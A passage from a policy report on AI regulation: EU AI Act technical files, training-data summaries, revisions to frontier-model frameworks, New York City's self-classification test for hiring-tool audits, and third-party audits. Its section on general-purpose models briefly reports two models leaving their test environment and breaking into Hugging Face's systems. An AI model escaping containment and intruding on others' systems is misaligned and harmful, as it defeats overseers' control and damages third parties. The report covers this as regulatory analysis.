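The vendor must at least defend some of these conclusions. Annex IV requires it to explain why its performance metrics are appropriate and what assumptions it made about the people affected. Suppose the vendor writes that 80% is appropriate because recruiters working alone shortlisted only 71% of qualified applicants in the same test. An inspector could then object that the recruiters had too little time, whereas the draft entry gives no reasons that an inspector could dispute.

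The entry on risks shows that the file can prompt a vendor to look for problems, but only to a limited extent. The vendor found the effect of career breaks because it tested for it. The Act requires a provider to consider discrimination but does not mention career breaks, so a vendor that checked only sex and age could have filled in the entry truthfully and missed the problem.

Suppose an applicant who spent two years caring for a parent ranks near the bottom of a list, is rejected, and complains eight months later. The file is strong evidence that the vendor knew about a remaining disadvantage of three places and sold the tool anyway, but it cannot show what happened to this applicant. An investigator needs the log for that, and the employer may lawfully have deleted it after six months. The investigator might instead run the CV through version 2.1 again, but the Act does not include a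 working copy of the system among the documents that must be kept for ten years.

### General-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models have had documentation duties since August 2025. According to the Commission, quoted in Heaton's *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier* (2026), they must record certain information and share it with the authorities or with downstream providers, meaning companies that build their own systems on the model. The documentation includes the model's architecture, its training, and the computing power and energy used to train it.

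If the CV vendor builds on another company's language model, the quality of the vendor's file depends partly on that company. The Act requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs. But the vendor may still describe its own 180,000 applications in detail and give only a paragraph to the far larger body of text used to train the language model.

Developers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training, so that copyright holders and others can enforce their rights. The Commission issued a six-page template for it in July 2025. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for completed summaries and by January 2026 had found four, plus a Microsoft document with a similar structure. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral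 or xAI. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market in August 2025, but Blankvoort and colleagues point out that many large developers had released updated models since the duty began.

They scored the five documents on up to 242 points, scoring transparency (whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct) separately from usefulness (whether people could find and understand it).

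| Model | Publisher | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

In its document, Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained on public data by stating that it follows the relevant laws on personal information. It is unclear whether Microsoft meant the document to fulfil the duty. Bria scored well partly because it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires little information. The scorers judged each document's contents and had no access to the training data, so an untrue summary could have scored well if it was clear and complete.

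California has a separate law on training data, AB 2013, and the first disclosures under it were vague. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's short statement names publicly available data, data from partners, and information from users and human trainers. Google published one brief statement for services ranging from advertising to YouTube. A copyright holder could not tell from such categories whether either company had used a particular book. A regulator that checked only whether a statement existed would still count both disclosures as successes.

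Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents about general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine for companies is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). It has also opened a channel for downstream providers to complain about inadequate technical documentation. That could help the CV vendor, which will notice missing information sooner than the office will.

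The duties begin only when a developer puts a model on the EU market, because the Act excludes earlier research, testing and development. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two models had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that the documentation duties may not cover such models, because the developer was still testing them. If so, the law may not require developers to document a model during testing, when they know least about how it behaves.

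### Frameworks and transparency reports in US law

American frontier-model laws rely more on publication. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report with the model's intended uses, any restrictions on use and a summary of their risk assessments. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require confidential quarterly reports on catastrophic risk from models that developers use internally. These reports can cover unreleased models, which the EU's rules may miss.

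Most leading developers were already publishing frameworks when California's legislature made them compulsory in SB 53. It did so because, in its words, which *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and cases, quotes, "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". A transparency report mainly provides evidence about one model at one time. A framework is closer to a commitment, and the state can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to follow its own. But the developer writes the framework and can revise it. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

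In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) examined how well outsiders can follow such revisions. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 individual commitments across 12 revisions. For each material change, Zhu tested whether someone who read only the developer's changelog or announcement would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. The developers had published accounts of eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes. The accounts failed this test for 64% of those changes, or 30% if an account only has to mention the general class of commitment.

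Google DeepMind had previously illustrated one danger threshold with AI research moving at twice its 2020–2024 pace. The new version referred only to acceleration from "historical rates", although the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". Without a number, it is hard to show that a developer has crossed the threshold.

Of the existing commitments that changed, 75% became weaker, moved to another document or disappeared. Developers also added 173 new commitments, and if these count as changes, slightly under half of all changes were weakenings. 70% of weakenings went unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthened commitments. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the weakenings, since staff who write changelogs may simply be more eager to describe what they have added.

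The 30% figure is more reliable than the 64% figure because the model coders used as a check mostly agreed on which changes an account had left out entirely, but often disagreed on whether it had described the others fully. A language model did the first round of coding and Zhu made the final decisions. No other person coded the changes independently. Both figures exclude five revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up text showing every edit.

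Zhu recommends that the law require developers to list every material change to their frameworks and say whether it strengthens or weakens them. A marked-up text would largely provide this. The list would take developers little effort and make it harder to weaken a framework unnoticed. In the EU, developers that sign the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models must send the AI Office each updated framework within five business days, so the office can already compare versions if it has the staff.

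Even a complete history would not settle what the commitments mean. The EU's code requires each framework to describe who in the company owns, monitors and checks systemic risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a whole report on how to interpret that commitment, with a detailed checklist.

Publication also cannot show that a developer's account of itself is true. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* acknowledges that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check. It considers the incentive to mislead weak, partly because the written record would count against the developer if its claims later proved false. This deterrent works only if someone discovers the truth another way, such as through an incident, a whistleblower or an audit.

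### What developers disclose in practice

No outsider can yet study a representative set of technical files for high-risk systems, because the documentation duty does not apply until December 2027 and authorities must treat the files as confidential. The nearest evidence comes from public documentation, most of it voluntary. Researchers proposed its standard forms in 2018 and 2019: datasheets, which describe a dataset's origin and composition, and model cards, which describe a model's intended use, performance and limitations.

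Developers adopted these forms unevenly. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an analysis of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, which found that only 44.2% of the platform's models had one. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. But about 60% described uses for which the model was unsuitable, and fewer than 20% explained how to interpret its workings. Developers can copy the architecture from their own code, but they have to investigate before they can describe unsuitable uses, so the headings most likely to prompt an investigation are among those they most often leave out.

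The largest companies do not reliably disclose more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on a 100-point scale for what they disclose about how they build their main models, how the models perform and how people use them. The average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in the middle, averaging 36. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

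The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025, partly because of new criteria and the inclusion of companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies can easily stop disclosing information voluntarily, which is an argument for making disclosure a legal duty.

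Wan and colleagues also found that developers publish many test results but often too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorised answers. The CV tool's file could have the same weakness. An accuracy of 80% would mean little if some of the test applicants had also been in the training data.

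### Should smaller firms write less?

The main objection to these duties is their cost. Testing a system by group, documenting its data and maintaining written procedures take much the same effort whether a company has ten customers or ten thousand, so the burden falls hardest on small providers. The European Parliament and Council accepted part of this argument when they amended the Act in 2026, finding that the late arrival of standards and national authorities had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected", though they gave no figure. A company without a standard to follow has to work out what "appropriate" means and justify its answer in writing.

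The amendment gave "small mid-cap" companies relief that small and medium-sized firms already had. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines small mid-caps as firms that are larger than these but have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. They may now complete a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept, and may have quality management proportionate to their size. Many vendors of hiring tools would meet these limits.

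However, a small provider can do as much harm as a large one. A vendor with 20 staff might rank a million applicants a year. If its file contains less detail about testing, an applicant who later alleges discrimination has less evidence to rely on, and so does the vendor if it wants to prove it was careful. Some evidence also suggests that size is not what keeps documentation poor. The best training-data summaries that Blankvoort and colleagues found came from organisations much smaller than the six large developers that had published none. The sample is tiny, and several of the organisations in it release their models openly and have their own reasons to be transparent, but it shows that smaller organisations can complete at least a six-page template well.

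The Act leaves the design of the simplified form to the Commission, and how much proof is lost depends on that design. Smaller firms must still provide all the elements of Annex IV, only "in a simplified manner", and their quality management must still be rigorous enough to ensure compliance. Replacing descriptions of architecture and company procedures with short answers could save them a great deal of work. Letting them summarise the test results, the origin of the data or the history of changes would weaken the evidence much more, because an investigator can ask a company to explain its architecture years later but cannot recreate a test that nobody recorded.

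## Self-classification: when the regulated party decides whether a law applies

Under self-classification, the regulated party initially decides whether a law applies to its system. A company that concludes that the law doesn't apply writes no documentation, orders no audit and appoints no overseer, and it may not have to tell anybody. Its reading of one unsettled term in the law's scope can therefore determine whether it carries out any of these duties. New York City and the EU both rely on self-classification, but only the EU requires some parties that claim to be outside the rules to say so publicly.

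### New York City's three-part test

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers and employment agencies that use a hiring tool to have it audited for bias every year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), its answers to common questions, that the tool's vendor is not responsible for the audit but may commission one for its customers.

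The employer must keep the summary of results on its website for at least six months after it last uses the tool. It must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

All this applies only if the tool serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the phrase three meanings, any one of which is enough:

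- The employer relies solely on the tool's score, ranking or other simplified output.
- The employer uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other.
- The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

Suppose a bank and an insurer both use the CV-ranking tool to fill posts in New York. Each also has a recruiter read every CV and gives every applicant a written test. The bank weights the tool's score at 40% and the recruiter's opinion and the test at 30% each, so it needs an audit. The insurer weights the recruiter's opinion at 40% and the tool and the test at 30% each, so it needs neither an audit nor a notice. The software is identical, and an applicant to both companies could not tell the difference. An employer that weighted all three equally would also be outside the law, because the tool would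 not outweigh the other criteria.

A tool's stated weight can also differ from its actual influence. Suppose the insurer switches to equal weights, and its recruiters and its test give nearly everyone between 60 and 70 points, while the tool's scores range from 0 to 100. One applicant gets 90 from the tool, 60 from the recruiter and 60 in the test, an average of 70. Another gets 50, 70 and 70, an average of about 63. The second applicant scored higher with both the recruiter and the test, but the tool's score put the first one ahead overall. Lawyers could disagree about whether the insurer has used the tool to "overrule" the other factors. Many employers will have no weights at all. A recruiter who reads down the ranked list until there are enough people to interview has never decided how much the ranking counts.

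The test does bring some employers under the law. Screening at any stage counts, so an employer that uses the tool to cut 400 applicants to 50 before a recruiter reads anything relies solely on the tool at that stage. But an employer that uses the same software to search a bank of old CVs and invite people to apply is not covered, since those people are not yet candidates.

The department wrote the test over two rounds of public comment. During the second, Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* objected that the draft defined the covered tools too narrowly. The final rule covers more computing techniques than the draft did, but whether a tool is covered still depends on how much weight an employer gives its output.

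### The impact ratio and pooled data

An employer that accepts it is covered must publish an impact ratio for each group of applicants. This ratio is the share of the group's members who move forward (its selection rate) divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The auditor calculates it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

Suppose the bank now lets the tool choose whom to interview, as does a retailer that hires in the city. The figures are invented.

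| Employer | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 120 of 400 (30%) | 66 of 300 (22%) | 0.22 ÷ 0.30 = 0.73 |
| Retailer | 180 of 600 (30%) | 224 of 700 (32%) | 1.00 (highest group) |
| Both together | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 290 of 1,000 (29%) | 0.29 ÷ 0.30 = 0.97 |

American employers usually compare such ratios with 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", a convention from federal anti-discrimination practice, a lower ratio suggests that a selection method may be putting a group at an unlawful disadvantage and deserves investigation. The bank's ratio is 0.73. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a gap this large would appear only about 2% of the time if men and women had the same underlying prospects at the bank. The gap almost disappears in the pooled figures.

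The bank may lawfully publish the pooled figure. Under the final rule, an employer can rely on an audit that uses other employers' data if it gave the auditor its own data, or if it has never used the tool before. In one of the rule's examples, even an employer with three years of statistically significant records may choose an audit based on several employers. The employers do not have to be hiring for the same type of job, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The published summary must explain where the data came from, but the rule does not require a separate ratio for each employer. A woman applying to the bank could therefore read that the ratio is 0.97 and have no way to find out that the bank's own ratio is 0.73.

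Pooling is useful because ratios for small groups are unreliable. In one of the rule's examples, a tool scores 168 applicants, of whom four are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. If one of the four had scored differently, the group's rate could have moved by 25 percentage points. The auditor may leave out a group only if it makes up less than 2% of the data, and these four make up slightly more. Publishing the employer's own ratios beside the pooled ones would keep the benefit of larger numbers without hiding a result like the bank's.

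For tools that score applicants without selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In a comment on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page in January 2023, the auditing company Holistic AI warned that some distributions of scores could make this measure misleading. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio between the two shares is 1.00, which indicates parity, even if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and all of them are men.

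Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so the bank could publish 0.73 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. An honest audit may therefore give an applicant evidence for a lawsuit, whereas an employer that decides the law does not apply to it publishes nothing.

### Null compliance

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, or about 5% and 3%. *New Research*, from Consumer Reports, which took part in the study, gives figures for the 267 employers that had open jobs covered by the law at the time. Of these, 14 had posted audit reports and 12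 had posted notices, or about 5% and 4%.

The study found no audit for about 95% of employers, but it cannot show how many of them were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance, meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a breach or a sign that the law does not apply. They list seven possible explanations for finding nothing. The right-hand column below shows how the city's rule applies to each.

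| Possible explanation | Is the employer in breach? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses a covered tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit but has chosen not to post it | Yes, if the tool is covered |
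| It sends notices by post or email | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It has posted the documents where they are hard to find | Probably, since the summary must be "clear and conspicuous" |

Better searching would help only with the last of these. To tell the others apart, an investigator would need information from inside the company, and even then could disagree with it about whether the tool "substantially assists" its recruiters. Knowing how many employers use hiring tools would at least put an upper limit on the number of breaches, but Wright and colleagues found no reliable figure. The number of compliant employers is also uncertain, because a cautious company might post an audit that the law did not require.

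The law also gives employers a reason to avoid audits. The fine is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day, so a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer that never commissions an audit creates no ratio for a claimant to cite, and Wright and colleagues consider this a strong incentive to remain ignorant.

The same incentive makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be treating groups fairly, or employers with worse results may have withheld their audits or decided that the law did not apply. Nobody can tell which explanation is right, or whether the law has reduced discrimination, using only the audits that employers chose to post.

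The study covers the law's first months, when auditors were scarce and employers had little experience. More employers may have complied since, but the problem of interpretation does not depend on how many audits appear.

### How the city enforced the law

A regulator could have done what the students could not, because it has legal powers to ask employers for information. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's first two years of enforcement and found that enforcement "ineffective". The fullest account is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for a consultancy that advises employers on the audits the law requires.

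DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department found one problem among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems when they examined the same companies' published audits. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The department had prepared a formal workbook for such reviews and could consult the city's technology office, but it used neither when deciding whether there were violations.

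The 17 problems are potential violations that the department has not confirmed. The count also doesn't measure null compliance. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department took the 32 names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed companies with published audits. All 32 had already accepted, at least in public, that the law applied to them. Neither the department nor the Comptroller, in reviewing the department's work on those 32, checked an employer that had posted nothing.

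For such employers, the department relied on complaints. Hoodline (2026) reported that it had received only two about automated hiring tools. Part of the reason was the city's 311 hotline. When the Comptroller's auditors called it with test complaints, three quarters of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

Even a perfect hotline would not have solved the problem, because the department asks complainants to name the tool, describe any notice they received and explain the suspected violation. Applicants usually learn about a tool from the notice, and an employer that considers its tool exempt does not send one, so the applicants with the most reason to complain are the least likely to know that they can.

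The department nevertheless told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, although its methods could hardly have found any. Six months earlier, its commissioner at the time had explained some of the difficulty to the city council, saying that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

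Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tried it. If the auditors are right, the department could have asked a sample of large employers which tools they use and how they weigh the results.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, technical advice on bias audits, and interviews and demonstrations of tools. Most of what it accepted will improve its checks on employers that publish audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to investigate fully the potential violations that the auditors had listed. It also declined to set up a process for finding violations without complaints,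 which was the proposal most likely to reach employers that do not publish audits.

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an early focus on algorithmic decision-making. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools now. A more assertive department may reverse the decision not to search for violations.

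The rule appears not to have changed. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's rule page lists only the version in effect since 5 July 2023. In August 2026 the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still linked to that rule and mentioned no amendment. The AEDT page also described what people could report and linked to an online complaint form.

Two recent city council measures would not require an employer with no audit to explain why it has none. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in May 2026 and still in committee in June, that would create an office of AI oversight within the department to receive complaints and recommend enforcement. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees.

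### The EU exemption in Article 6(3)

The EU's high-risk rules contain a similar exemption. A system whose use is listed in Annex III of the AI Act is normally high-risk, but Article 6(3) exempts it if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not "materially influencing" the outcome of decisions. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, and can claim the exemption if the system meets at least one of four conditions. The Act's preamble gives examples of these conditions.

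| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents or spotting duplicate applications |
| It improves the result of work that a person has already completed | Polishing the language of a finished draft |
| It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review | Checking whether a teacher's marks depart from that teacher's usual pattern |
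| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Indexing, searching or translating files |

The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. The CV-ranking tool does this to every applicant, so the vendor cannot claim the exemption by arguing that its ranking is only preparatory or that recruiters make the final decision.

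This is much firmer than New York's test. The bank and the insurer would both be using a high-risk system, whatever weight they gave the score. The profiling rule depends on what the software does, which an inspector can establish by running it, and leaves less room for a self-serving account of how recruiters think.

The classification is unclear again for the version of the tool that writes a three-sentence summary of each CV and gives no score. The vendor could call this a preparatory task, but if choosing what a recruiter will read amounts to evaluating the applicant, the tool is profiling and cannot be exempt. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification include worked examples, but many products will not clearly match any of them.

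If the vendor claims the exemption, it must write down its assessment before it puts the summary tool on the market, and give the assessment to national authorities on request. It must also register itself and the tool in an EU database, most of which is public. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the entry gives the tool's intended purpose, the condition the vendor relies on and a short summary of its reasons.

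In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish this registration duty as part of the Digital Omnibus. Providers would still have had to write the assessment, but nobody outside the company would have known it existed. The Commission said the change would spare companies paperwork for systems that perform only narrow or procedural tasks. The European Parliament and the Council kept the duty when they adopted the Omnibus in 2026.

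Each provider would have saved little work, since most of it is in the assessment, which the register entry draws on. The Commission's argument is stronger if thousands of providers have to register trivial tools. But the more providers use the exemption, the more an authority needs to know who they are. The Commission can also add, change or remove conditions based on evidence, and the register is an obvious place to look for that evidence.

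### What registration makes visible

Both laws ask how far a tool influences a human decision, and both let an interested party answer. They differ in what remains afterwards.

| | New York City | EU, Article 6(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Each employer | The provider, once for all its customers |
| What the answer depends on | The weight the employer gives the output | The task for which the provider intends the system, and whether it profiles people |
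| Written reasons | None required | Required before sale |
| Public trace of a claim to be outside the rules | None | An entry in the EU database |
| Consequence of an audit or file that is missing | Outsiders cannot interpret it | Outsiders can check whether the provider has claimed the exemption |

Suppose an applicant in Germany suspects that an employer's summary tool has treated her unfairly. She finds the tool in the database, where the vendor claims that it performs a preparatory task. If she thinks the claim is wrong, she can take the entry to the national authority, and so can a competitor that has paid to comply in full. The authority can demand the full assessment, test the tool and order the vendor to comply. It can also fine the vendor for misclassifying the tool to avoid the rules. An applicant to the insurer in New York has nothing comparable to show the department.

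Registration manages the uncertainty about what "preparatory" means without resolving it, because a named company has taken a position that others can find and challenge.

The registration requirement also covers only one way out of the EU's rules. A provider has to register if it accepts that its system has a use listed in Annex III and then claims the exemption. If it decides that its keyword counter is not an AI system, or that its search tool is meant for "talent management" and not recruitment, it registers nothing. Outsiders cannot distinguish such a company from one that has never considered the law or one that has ignored it. Null compliance can therefore occur in the EU too, and a provider that wants to avoid attention has a reason to prefer the routes that require no registration.

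The EU leaves classification to the provider, which knows less than the employer about how recruiters actually use a tool. A provider may honestly register a summary tool as preparatory, while a busy recruiter rejects half the applicants based on three-sentence summaries. The entry would describe the intended purpose accurately but mislead readers about the tool's effect. None of this has been tested in practice, because the high-risk rules do not yet apply.

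### When self-classification is defensible

Despite these problems, some self-classification is hard to avoid. Wright and colleagues themselves say regulators commonly let companies work out whether a rule applies to them. Otherwise, an authority would have to classify every system before anyone could use it. Because the definition of AI might be very broad, that could mean examining thousands of scoring spreadsheets and keyword filters, most of which would create no duties under the law.

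Delay is another drawback of an approval procedure. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, told the department in 2023 that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year and needed data analytics to process them. It objected that even the ten-day notice period would prolong staff shortages. Approval would probably take far longer than ten days.

Companies also know more than regulators about their own systems. Only the bank can say how its recruiters use a ranking, and only the vendor can readily say what its software was built to do. A department that says it lacks expertise in AI might not classify tools any better than the companies that use them, and it would have to get most of its information from those companies anyway.

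These arguments support letting companies decide first, but not without outside scrutiny. In many countries, people calculate their own income tax. This works best for wages, because the tax authority can check what people declare against separate reports from their employers. It works less well for cash earnings that nobody else records.

The EU's exemption comes closer to the wage case than New York's test does. The vendor's claim is on record, and an inspector can compare it with the product and the brochure. The insurer's claim that its tool counts for 30% is not on record, and it is hard to check because it depends on how much weight recruiters give the tool in their own judgment. A city that wanted to keep self-classification could start by asking what the tool does, for instance whether it scores, ranks or filters applicants, instead of how much weight it carries. More employers would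 then need audits, including some whose recruiters do ignore the ranking, but two companies using the same function of the same tool would have the same duties.

The authority must also examine some of the companies that say they are outside the law. If it reviews only published audits, as the department did, only employers that complied risk criticism. Wrongly claiming to be outside the law must also have worse consequences for a company than publishing an honest audit. It is doubtful that it does in New York, where publishing a low impact ratio can lead to a lawsuit, while companies that publish nothing have rarely even been questioned.

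The easiest improvement would be an annual declaration. Employers above a certain size could state whether they use software to score, rank or filter applicants in the city and, if they have no audit, which part of the test they rely on. The insurer could explain in a few lines that it gives more weight to its recruiters' opinions. That explanation might still be wrong, but the department would know which employers to ask for their weights and could punish a false statement more easily than silence.

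## Third-party audits: criteria, access and independence

Even when a company accepts that a law covers its system, it still writes its own account of that system. An audit adds an outsider's judgement. The value of that judgement depends on the criterion the auditor applies, the evidence they can access and their freedom to report unfavourable findings. AI laws address these three matters very unevenly.

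### The parts of an audit

An audit has five parts. The example below is a voluntary audit of the CV-ranking tool.

| Part | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | What does the auditor examine? | Version 2.1 of the tool, as one employer has set it up |
| Audit criterion | What standard does the auditor apply? | The tool must shortlist qualified women at no less than 80% of the rate for qualified men |
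| Evidence | What can the auditor see? | A year of the employer's logs, and separate ratings of the same CVs by experienced recruiters |
| Auditor | Who judges, and who pays? | A firm that had no part in building the tool, which the vendor pays |
| Consequence | What follows from the result? | The vendor's contract obliges it to correct a failing tool |

A vendor that advertises its tool as "independently audited" has disclosed almost nothing about the audit's criteria, the auditor's access or the auditor's independence. A buyer could not tell from the phrase whether the auditor had tested for bias or only checked the vendor's password security.

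An evaluation measures what a system does and need not have a pass mark. Someone who runs 1,000 CVs through a CV-screening tool and publishes the shortlisting rates has evaluated it. The work becomes an audit when they compare those rates with a standard and report whether the tool meets it. Some outside testers help with a developer's testing and are not meant to give a verdict. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, describes assessors who supply expertise or extra staff during busy periods of testing, and who design specialised tests more than they check a developer's claims.

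An internal review may use the same criterion and evidence as an audit, but the company's own staff conduct it. A certification adds a formal decision that entitles the holder to do something, such as sell a product or display a mark.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), an American advocacy group, sorts assessments by how specific their question is and how independent the assessor is. In the most specific assessments, the assessor applies a defined benchmark or requirement, and a clear result can force a company to fix a fault or keep its product off the market. A more open investigation of a particular harm gives a less clear answer but can reveal that the established tests are inadequate. For example, an auditor whose criterion mentioned only sex would have passed the CV tool without noticing its problem with career breaks.

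### Outcomes, processes and promises

Auditors can examine a system's outcomes, how a company builds and supervises it, or whether the company follows its own published policy. The results may conflict. Suppose, using invented figures, that an auditor runs all three audits on a later version of the vendor's tool and on a competitor's.

| | Vendor's tool | Competitor's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified men shortlisted | 80% | 80% |
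| Qualified women shortlisted | 60% | 76% |
| Testing by sex before release | Thorough and recorded | None |
| Published policy | Withdraw the tool if the gap exceeds 25 percentage points | Test the tool every three months |
| Outcome audit: is the women's rate at least 80% of the men's? | Fails (75%) | Passes (95%) |
| Process audit: did the company test by sex before release? | Passes | Fails |
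| Adherence audit: did the company follow its policy? | Passes | Fails |

None of these verdicts is wrong. A woman applying for a job today has more to fear from the vendor's tool, but a regulator thinking about next year's versions might worry more about the competitor, which was lucky this time and would not notice if its next version did worse. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a framework that addresses both concerns, with a rubric for rating the maturity of the process and the quality of the outcomes, and interview questions for checking whether each person involved carried out their responsibilities.

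An adherence audit has a practical advantage when a law's terms are unsettled, because the auditor does not have to decide what "fair" or "safe" means. But the company chooses the criterion. The same software would have failed if the vendor had promised to withdraw it at a gap of 10 percentage points. Demanding promises are easier to break, so a company that expects an audit has a reason to promise less. Zhu's study of frontier developers' frameworks found that developers were weakening or dropping many commitments even before any law required an audit.

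### When the EU requires an outside assessor

Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act is a certification when a notified body carries it out and an internal review when the provider does. The CV vendor's assessment is an internal review.

A provider of a biometric system must have it assessed by a notified body unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications issued by the Commission. The current shortage of standards therefore increases the need for outside assessors. When police, immigration or asylum authorities intend to use the system, the national market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

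The notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the product's technical file. If satisfied, it issues a certificate, which lasts at most four years for Annex III systems. It then returns periodically to check that the provider still follows its procedures, and it must approve changes that could affect compliance. The Act bars notified bodies from assessing systems they helped design or market, and from selling consultancy that would compromise their judgement. However, the provider chooses the notified body and pays its fees.

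Each member state must name an authority to designate notified bodies and monitor them. Before a body can work on AI systems, it must show that it has staff who understand the relevant data and technology, even if it has years of experience with lifts or medical devices. The state then notifies the Commission and the other member states. Delays in setting up national authorities helped to postpone the high-risk rules and have also put designation at risk of delay. Providers do not need certificates for listed biometric uses until December 2027, but a notified body needs time to assess each system, so providers could face a queue if states designate bodies late.

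If a regulated product, such as a medical device, already needs outside assessment, the same body also checks the AI requirements. Providers assess the CV tool and some other systems themselves, so an authority investigating a complaint may be the first to examine those systems independently.

### What the Illinois auditor attests to

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to hire an outside auditor every year if it has trained a model above the Act's computing threshold and if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first meets these conditions, whichever is later.

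The auditor does not certify that a model is safe. The audit report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the Act, which requires a large developer to:

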